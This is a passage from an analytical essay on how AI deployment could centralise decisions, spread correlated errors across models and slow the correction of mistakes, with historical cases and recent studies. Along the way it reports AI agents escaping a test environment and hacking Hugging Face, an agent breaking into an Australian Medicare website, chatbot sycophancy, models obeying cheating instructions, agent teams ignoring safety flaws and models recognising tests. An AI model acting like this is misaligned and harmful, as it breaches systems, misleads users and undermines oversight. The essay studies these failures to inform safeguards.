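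This evidence is weaker than it looks because it concerns older information technology. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave it to later research to test whether firms that adopt AI centralize their decisions. Concentration is also a poor measure of centralization, because a large chain can still let its shops make their own decisions. A 2014 study of American and European manufacturers by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that software that gave plant managers better information was associated with more autonomy for them, while networks that made it easier to consult headquarters were associated with less. AI both improves managers' information and makes headquarters easier to consult, so these findings don't show which effect would be stronger.

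### What could keep decisions dispersed

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe several forces that work against centralization. Some knowledge may be hard to record, such as how to read a customer's face or handle a case so rare that the data hardly include it. Signals take time to travel, so a Mars rover has to act without waiting for instructions from Earth. The law may require a human doctor or pilot, and people may prefer that a human decide. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical limits to matter less as AI improves, though they concede that local decisions may work better in turbulent periods.

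In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on their chapter, Goldfarb argues that AI can also move knowledge from headquarters to local businesses. In a franchise, much of the unwritten skill in marketing and supply chains is at headquarters, while the local manager follows a manual. A café owner with a capable AI system could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb adds that AI lets one person do work that used to take a department, and that it is spreading fast. By late 2024, 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI. He grants that dispersal has dangers too, because it gives more people tools for cyberattacks.

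Goldfarb's argument is persuasive for markets where small firms can compete, but it applies less well to governments, since no citizen can set up a rival welfare office. Thousands of independent café owners who all consult the same AI model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their independence protects them less than it seems to.

### Better informed, or only more confident?

Better information at the centre would have saved many lives in China. Meng and colleagues could estimate harvests closely from weather, land and population, and a planner with satellite images could do at least as well today without relying on reports from frightened officials. But such estimates would not have helped in Bangladesh, where nobody had measured the arsenic. And the Australian department behind Robodebt already had warnings and chose not to act on them.

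Simulations can easily exaggerate the benefits of central planning. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026), a simulated planner had an average loss of about 0.10, against roughly 0.27 and 0.31 for two simulated markets. Fernández Salguero warns that the design favoured the planner. The planner used data on which inputs each industry needed, but the firms did not, and in a typical run about 41% of industries had no firm.

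Extra information can also raise confidence without improving judgement. In a 1965 experiment, Stuart Oskamp gave psychologists and psychology students a case history in four instalments and asked them the same 25 questions after each. Their accuracy went from 26% to 28%, while their confidence rose from 33% to 53%. An AI system makes better use of extra data than those readers did, so its accuracy should improve, but the official who reads its summary may still become more confident than the improvement justifies.

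The information may also become outdated, because a manager who expects headquarters to record what she learns and then run the café without her has less reason to learn anything new. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves expect people to have less incentive to invest in their skills.

AI would have to make a central authority much more accurate to offset the added risk of catastrophe from losing independent decision-makers. Suppose AI halves the authority's chance of a ruinous decision from 10% to 5%, while ten independent local decision-makers, each responsible for a tenth of the total, stay at 10%. Average losses are then half as large under the central authority. But by Sah's reasoning about the spread of outcomes, the chance of losing at least half of everything is 5% with one decision-maker and 0.16% with ten, so the central authority is about thirty times as likely to cause a loss that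 large. To match the ten local decision-makers, it would have to make a ruinous choice in only about one decision in 600.

A better-informed centre should therefore make fewer mistakes. But it lowers the risk of the worst ones only if its accuracy improves enormously, if the local decision-makers were all already copying each other, or if somebody can still stop it.

### Systems that agree with the person in charge

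Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. One cause is that developers train the models partly on people's ratings, and people like to be agreed with.

In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Shan Chen and colleagues asked five models to write notes telling patients to avoid one drug and take another instead. Both names referred to the same drug, as Tylenol and acetaminophen do, and the researchers had checked that the models could match the names. By default, OpenAI's GPT models wrote the misleading note every time, and the most resistant model did so in 42% of cases. When the researchers told the models they could refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first, two of the GPT models rejected 94% of the requests.

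A model's agreement also affects the user. In a 2026 *Science* paper, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that the 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving someone. In experiments with more than 1,600 people, those who received sycophantic advice about a personal conflict became more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the sycophantic model more.

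In 2025, Steve Rathje and colleagues found something similar for political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people. Short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, and chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. But participants judged the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. A minister could likewise mistake a chatbot's flattery for independent advice.

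Developers have reduced sycophancy in their models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model flattered users too heavily. Some testers had said beforehand that the model seemed slightly off, but the company released it because users in trials had liked it. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5, released that August, cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to less than 6%.

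None of these experiments tested a real official consulting a model about a real plan. Human subordinates flatter their superiors too, and the Chinese officials who reported impossible harvests in 1958 were far worse than any of these chatbots. The danger is greatest when a leader who used to hear from several candid people consults a model instead.

### Staff who could have refused

An organization that automates a task loses the people who might have refused to do it. In experiments that Nils Köbis and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, participants told an agent how to report the results of die rolls, with higher numbers earning more money. Fewer than half of the human agents followed an instruction to cheat as much as possible, but the AI models followed it in the great majority of cases. The best remedy was to add an explicit ban on that form of cheating, which requires someone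 to anticipate it.

Someone who orders cheating knows it is wrong, unlike someone who makes a sincere error. But the same reluctance to carry out orders also protects against honest mistakes, and Robodebt lost that protection when officers stopped checking each file. People can also follow up a case on their own initiative, as Denton Peterson did in 1976 after the CDC showed no interest in a single paralysed patient. An automated reporting system would only have recorded the case, unless its designers had foreseen the need to investigate further.

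The staff who remain may find it harder to be heard. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, argues that software organizations trust developers on technical matters but discount what they say about the consequences for users. Many developers don't see those consequences themselves. A developer who knows that a system keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes it may see this only as an engineering compromise, not a privacy issue. Gogoll's argument is conceptual, with no new data, but it gives a reason to doubt that a reporting channel would be enough.

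Designers could also build AI systems that report problems. In tests that the AI developer Anthropic described in 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed outsiders about apparent fraud when testers gave it access to email and told it to act boldly. Few organizations would want a model to contact outsiders, since it can misinterpret the evidence, but they could let it report to an internal auditor instead.

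### Why teams of agents pass over problems

Companies increasingly give work to teams of AI agents, systems that use software tools and carry out tasks with little supervision. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team takes as much care as a single agent running on the same model. In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to prioritize either safety or cost.

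Each team had one manager and eight coders, and each coder was responsible for one part of the program. The researchers ran most versions about thirty times and measured the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, teams scored 59 percentage points lower than a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models, and 5 or less for the two weakest. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's behaviour on its own, or in one kind of team, therefore poorly predicts its behaviour in another kind of team.

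In the sepsis task, the gap came mainly from diffusion of responsibility. Each coder kept to its own part, so teams were less likely to test the whole program on real data and discover that it would miss sick patients. When an agent did notice, it was more likely to ignore the problem or leave it to someone else. Once the researchers accounted for whether the program was tested, the problem discovered and a repair attempted, 84% of the gap disappeared. Diffusion of responsibility was a weaker explanation for the news task.

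| Change to the team | Result |
|---|---|
| Agents or the manager review each piece of work | No reliable improvement, even when told to look for safety problems |
| A shared group chat | Partial improvement with some models |
| A written statement of the safety goals | Modest, inconsistent improvement |
| One agent with responsibility for safety and power to change any file | Large improvement with most models |
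| The safety lead and the written statement together | The most reliable, close to a single agent in nearly every test |

The remedies also worked when teams wrote consulting proposals, some for dubious clients such as a firm that wanted to get around sanctions. Those teams had an ethics lead outside the chain of command instead of a safety lead.

The study tested only versions of Claude. Its use of the single agent as a standard is also debatable, because a hospital can't treat everyone. But the failure resembles one on Turner's list, in which nobody combines the available information. It happened even though the models had no careers to protect or superiors to fear, so removing fear from an organization won't by itself make its members speak up.

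### AI as a critic

The case for AI as a source of dissent is that anyone can ask a model to criticize a plan. A model costs little to run, is available before every decision, and can't be imprisoned for its criticism. With a model, a provincial official in 1959 could have asked for the ten best reasons to doubt the harvest figures without risking his post by writing them himself.

Some experiments suggest that such criticism helps. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had people answer questions about stories they could not read, while two AI models argued for opposing answers and quoted from the text. People who saw these debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who got no help. In a randomized trial in late 2024, the machine-learning conference ICLR had an AI system comment on about 20,000 reviews of papers submitted for its 2025 meeting. Of the reviewers who received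 comments, 27% revised their reviews. The trial showed that experts will act on AI criticism, but not that the conference chose better papers as a result.

When criticism is easy to produce, people can also get too many false alarms. An official who gets fifty objections to every plan, most of them wrong, will soon stop reading them. OpenAI reported in 2024 that a model it had trained to find errors in computer code caught more of them than paid human reviewers did, but also reported more nonexistent errors. Reviewers who worked with the model raised fewer false alarms than the model alone.

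People may also dismiss a critic who is only following instructions. In experiments from 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups thought of more good solutions when one member truly disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. People know that an AI critic objects because someone told it to, and Rathje's participants already regarded disagreeable chatbots as biased.

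These studies concern factual questions, code and peer reviews, which are very different from persuading a government to drop a favourite policy. Mao had Peng Dehuai's letter at Lushan, so a better-written letter from a machine would probably have changed nothing. Frances Kelsey's questions worked because Merrell could not sell thalidomide until it had answered them. Srinivasan and colleagues similarly found that review by other agents had little effect, while an agent that could change files had a large one. An AI critic is likely to help leaders who want to find their mistakes. It could restrain other leaders only if its findings went to a body that can withhold approval and the leader could not rewrite the critic's instructions.

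### The dismissals at OpenAI

Dissent also matters inside the companies that build AI, because a flaw in one model can reach every organization that uses it. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit, to investigate. That autumn, the company fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

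OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Forlini reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

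The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of reading an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, they write that she had been given access for recruiting and had asked for it to be removed, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep advanced models possible to monitor. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything and that senior people supported the work. All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press.

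Outsiders can't tell who is right while OpenAI withholds the details. Both accounts could be largely true, because a company can enforce a genuine confidentiality rule and lose useful critics by doing so. The three were also much freer than Peng Dehuai. They published their letter on October 8, a week after the *Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals, and the national press covered it.

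In the letter, the three mainly worry that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Nobody has measured this, and the three have an obvious interest in saying it. But even a justified dismissal can discourage other critics if they don't know which rule the person broke. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organizations, which would be useful whichever side is right.

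## Would AI deployment delay the detection of errors, spread them and make them harder to undo?

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) think an honest mistake by an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. Their plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* therefore leaves out such mistakes and concentrates on people who misuse AI and on AI systems that knowingly act against their developers' wishes. Their argument works well for errors whose harm appears within weeks, as in the swine flu vaccination, but much less well for errors whose harm appears slowly, as with the arsenic in Bangladesh's wells.

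### What DeepMind means by a mistake

An AI mistake, in this sense, is harm that the user did not intend and that the AI system did not know its output would cause. Shah and colleagues use "know" broadly. If the cause of the harm lies in the model or its training, they call the failure misalignment, even if the model could not have described the cause. A mistake comes from something outside the system that it had no information about. For example, an AI system running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance. A medical system that reads only digital files might give bad advice because the doctors shared a crucial fact only in conversation.

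The researchers expect such mistakes to stay small. Places where a few actions could do enormous damage usually have defences against saboteurs, which should stop accidents too. In industries where accidents are the main worry, safety engineering already makes severe harm very unlikely. But they count harm as severe only if it is bad enough to "significantly harm humanity", which would probably exclude thalidomide.

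They allow two exceptions. First, an AI system doing original research might develop a dangerous technology without realising it. Their example is mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Scientists warned about it in 2024, before anyone had made it. Second, in warfare, fear of falling behind could lead armies to deploy AI despite the stakes.

They also suggest four remedies, and past cases show a weakness in each.

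| Remedy | How it would work | What it might have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Make AI more capable | A better system makes fewer mistakes | Arsenic, which nobody had measured in the wells |
| Keep AI away from extreme stakes | People keep control of decisions such as using nuclear weapons | Nile perch, because releasing a few hundred fish looked like a small act |
| Use shields | A separate system checks that each action is safe, as in one data centre's cooling | Arsenic, because the standard water tests left it out |
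| Deploy in stages | The stakes rise as engineers find and fix faults, as with self-driving cars | Nile perch, which stayed scarce for twenty years |

### Why safety practice needs early signs of harm

DeepMind counts harm as the result of a mistake only if it follows from a short series of an AI system's outputs. If harm builds up over a long period, so that people in principle have plenty of time to counteract it, DeepMind calls it a structural risk, and its plan leaves out most such risks. An AI system that recommended untested tube wells for twenty years would probably count as a structural risk. DeepMind's claim that mistakes are rarely severe is therefore partly true by definition, and it offers no reassurance about errors like the one in Bangladesh.

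The argument about saboteurs has a different weakness. Most defences against saboteurs keep out people who have no permission to act, but don't check whether those with permission are right. The doctors who prescribed thalidomide and the officials who ran Robodebt had permission, and so would an AI system that a ministry had installed itself.

Safety engineering has a much better record, especially in aviation. Air crashes are sudden and public, and investigators can usually work out what failed from the wreckage. When the first visible sign of harm takes ten years to appear, as it did with arsenic, engineers have nothing to investigate until then.

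More capable AI would help most where the evidence exists but nobody has put it together. In 1960, a system that read every German hospital's birth records could have found the thalidomide cases quickly. In Bangladesh, a capable model might have suggested testing for arsenic, since the World Health Organization listed it as a hazard, but somebody would still have had to collect water samples and send them to a laboratory. If the model had relied on the experts of the time, it would probably have described the groundwater as safe.

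### How often different models make the same mistake

A wrong answer from one popular model can reach millions of people before anyone notices. Switching some of them to a competitor's model may not help much, because developers train their models on much of the same public text, use similar methods, and sometimes build on the same base model. Customers of different developers can therefore make correlated errors, as Bangladesh's well buyers did, while believing they have chosen independently.

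Suppose a welfare office has one AI model decide a million yes-or-no cases and a second model check them. Used alone, the first gets 10% of cases wrong and the second 5%. A wrong decision goes undetected only if both models get the same case wrong.

| How the errors are related | Wrong decisions that slip through | Share of the first model's errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5,000 | 95% |
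| Correlation of 0.3 | About 25,000 | About 75% |
| The first model shares all the second's errors | 50,000 | 50% |

Each model's accuracy is the same in every row. Both models are wrong in a share *pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)) of cases, where *p* and *q* are their error rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the formula and the two error rates.

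A correlation of about 0.3 is realistic. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models and, using one method of reading the models' internal activity, found an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Both models in a mixed-family pair still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another method, mixing families made the result slightly worse. An office choosing a second model should therefore care at least as much about its accuracy as about who made it.

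Studies of larger groups of models have also found shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

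Unanimous agreement among AI models can also mislead. Kohli (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. Nine judges with that correlation are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones under a standard formula, 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391). Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6.

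Human panels had the equivalent of four to six independent votes, but this comparison favours the humans because Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct and simulated the human panels from those same people's answers. Many of the sentences were also ambiguous, so some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable readings.

Mathematics problems, which have clearer answers, show the same pattern. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed the same 17 of the 330 problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate predicted from how often pairs of models failed together. Seventeen is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure of every model. But the result suggests that comparing models two at a time underestimates how often all of them fail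 at once.

### What shared errors do to everyone else

Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to pick the best quarter of applicants for the same job. About a fifth of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had picked at random. Some of the applicants rejected everywhere were unsuitable, and human recruiters would have rejected them too. But an applicant whom the models wrongly reject has little chance of finding a firm that judges differently.

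Agreement between models is useful when they are right. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, put AI traders into a simulated market and told them an asset's true value. The more AI traders there were, the closer the price came to that value. The researchers then gave every trader the same commentary, falsely claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30% too high. When AI traders made up the whole market, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. In a separate test of seven models, the more capable ones behaved more alike, whether or not the same company had made them.

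The false commentary also included an instruction to act on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured the traders' obedience. Real markets include people who have other sources of information and can profit from correcting a wrong price. Even so, the experiment illustrates a problem with judging models one at a time. A government could replace a mediocre model with a better one, make fewer errors on average, and still be more exposed to the rare error that every user makes at the same time.

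*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that AI coding assistants standardised programmers' style and default settings, which programmers left to the model, but not their general approaches to a problem, which they chose themselves. How far AI spreads an error therefore depends partly on how much users delegate, and users will probably delegate more as they start giving agents whole tasks.

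Planners could also spread users across several models. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) calculates when giving different farms different models is worthwhile, even though some farms would get slightly less accurate advice. The answer depends on assumptions about how much harm shared errors do to everyone else. Individual farmers have little reason to accept worse advice for the sake of variety, so someone planning for the whole region would have to arrange it.

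### Faster monitoring, and what it would miss

AI could shorten many delays like those in the historical cases. A company that runs a model on its own computers can record every answer it gives, so investigators could list everyone who received a given piece of bad advice. An AI system could also search millions of medical records each night for unusual clusters, like the birth defects caused by thalidomide.

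But more computing power can't make a slow harm appear sooner. Suppose an AI tutor teaches children to read fluently but leaves them worse at following a long argument. Their test scores might look fine for years. If nearly every school used the same tutor, researchers would also have few other children to compare them with.

Tests before release can miss faults that appear in ordinary use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, describe one such failure in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Epic, an American medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so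 in the test data the tool was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

Language models add a difficulty that drugs such as thalidomide did not, because the models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues reported that leading models distinguished test conversations from real ones far more often than chance. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but the possibility makes a good result less reassuring.

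### The Medicare breach

News of a failure can also spread slowly after a company finds it. On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a research task about medical spending broke into an Australian website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what followed, based on emails and messages the government released to parliament.

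| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks in and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the weakness in the website | 88 |
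| About September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and test runs, so the evidence had been in its records from the start. It then took 29 days to tell the Australians, and sent the news to an inbox for security reports from the public. The prime minister said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

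The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had read patients' records or kept its access to the website. The breach may not count as a mistake in DeepMind's sense, since the agent broke in to complete its task. But the delays would have been the same for a more harmful error. Better automatic monitoring could have eliminated at most 54 of the 92 days. The rest passed because people who knew about the breach did not promptly tell others.

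A reporting deadline would shorten that part of the delay. European data protection law gives organisations 72 hours to tell a regulator about most breaches of personal data. Under a similar rule for AI incidents, counted from August 12, Australia would have heard almost four weeks earlier. But the rule would work only if companies looked for incidents, and a strict deadline gives them a small incentive not to.

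### Withdrawing AI after a mistake

An AI company can usually correct its product much faster than a drug company can. OpenAI took days to withdraw the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, while the American recall of thalidomide tablets took almost eight months. In this respect AI makes errors easier to undo, and relying on a few central providers helps, because one correction to a model can reach every customer at once.

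That advantage disappears once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Anyone can then copy and run the model, and the developer can't recall the copies. Shah and colleagues describe such releases as irreversible. Some actions by AI agents also can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a record or publishing a dangerous discovery. These actions have to be checked beforehand, as the introduction of the Nile perch should have been.

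Dependence on AI can also make errors harder to undo. A hospital can switch off a faulty diagnostic system in a minute, but it then needs doctors who can still do the work without it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share in which these doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% in the months afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than randomly chosen groups, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain the fall.

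Families in Bangladesh faced the same problem when they gave up contaminated wells and had to go back to dirtier water. David Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can later correct. Following his advice would mean keeping staff in practice and leaving some offices on the old system. Both cost money every year and look wasteful until the AI system fails, so managers under pressure to save will be tempted to cut them first.

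Shared errors may limit how much a quick withdrawal can achieve. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a theoretical paper with invented figures, argues that backups, detection and the ability to reverse actions reduce only the risk from faults that differ between agents. A fault in a model they all share hits them together, so it must be prevented. This is plausible for a financial crash, which could be over in minutes, but it goes too far as a general rule. Americans vaccinated against swine flu in 1976 all faced the risk of the same side effect, and monitoring still limited the harm because vaccinating the whole country would have taken months, which left time to stop.

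### Does slow adoption leave time to correct mistakes?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect most AI adoption to be slow enough for people to adapt. They point out that new methods reach consequential decisions long after researchers invent them. They and their colleagues studied about 50 ways organisations use predictions to make decisions about individuals, such as assessing criminal risk. Most of the systems relied on decades-old statistical methods. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because each stage of testing on public roads had to be safe enough to justify the next.

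They also distinguish having access to AI from using it much, noting that many American adults were using generative AI by August 2024 but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. They think regulators have time to act on early accidents, as happened after a sudden stock market crash in 2010, when regulators set new limits on automated trading.

Progress since then has weakened Narayanan and Kapoor's case, mostly on the technical side. The independent evaluator METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Shah and colleagues warned that if AI speeds up AI research, people could have very little time to notice and react to new problems. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that better models do no harm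 until somebody uses them. Adoption remains gradual. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 16% of American employees said they used AI at work every day.

Their reply is weaker for organisations that already depend on AI. Once an office has built its routines around one model, the supplier can replace that model overnight without anyone redesigning a building or retraining staff, and the new model starts with all the old one's users.

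Slow adoption is also no protection unless somebody looks for harm in the meantime, as nobody did while tube wells spread across Bangladesh.

### AI that prescribes drugs, and AI that reviews them

A pilot in Utah tries to use the early period better. On October 5, 2026, the state began letting an AI system from a company called Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne without a visit to a doctor. The company says this is a first for the United States. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026), describes how a physician's supervision loosens:

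| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews every prescription afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

This combines approval before release with monitoring afterwards, and it starts with a medical condition that is rarely dangerous. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, which excludes isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects. The list probably protects patients more than the reviews do, because it limits how much harm a mistake can cause.

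If one patient in 33 had a bad outcome, a review of the first 100 patients would have about a 95% chance of including at least one such case. With 500 patients, the same chance applies to a problem that affects about one in 170. Rarer harms would probably appear only after the physician had stopped checking every case. The stages also depend on the number of patients rather than time, so a busy service could pass both limits before a slow side effect appeared.

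A physician who reads a prescription mainly checks whether it looks right. If the physician and the AI system learned the same mistaken advice, both will approve prescriptions based on it. Following up with the patients would test the advice itself. The results also apply only to one version of the system, so it would make sense to return to full supervision for a while after a major update.

The FDA, the American drug regulator, has moved faster in giving AI to its own staff. In May 2025 it announced that all its centres would start using generative AI, and in June it introduced Elsa, a tool that can summarise reports of side effects and compare drug labels. CNN reported in July that some employees had seen Elsa invent studies. The agency's head of AI acknowledged that Elsa, like other language models, could make things up, and the commissioner said that staff did not have to use it.

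Faster review could save many lives, as Sam Peltzman's criticism of drug delays implies. AI might also have helped Frances Kelsey's team find the faults in the thalidomide application within minutes, if someone had given the AI the original data instead of the company's summary.

The larger danger is that drug companies and the FDA could rely on similar models. If a company uses a model to analyse a trial and write the application, the FDA reviewer's model may miss the same flaws as the company's. The FDA's review would then provide little independent check. The agency could measure this risk by planting errors in old applications, having the models that companies use rewrite those applications, and counting how many of the errors its own model misses.
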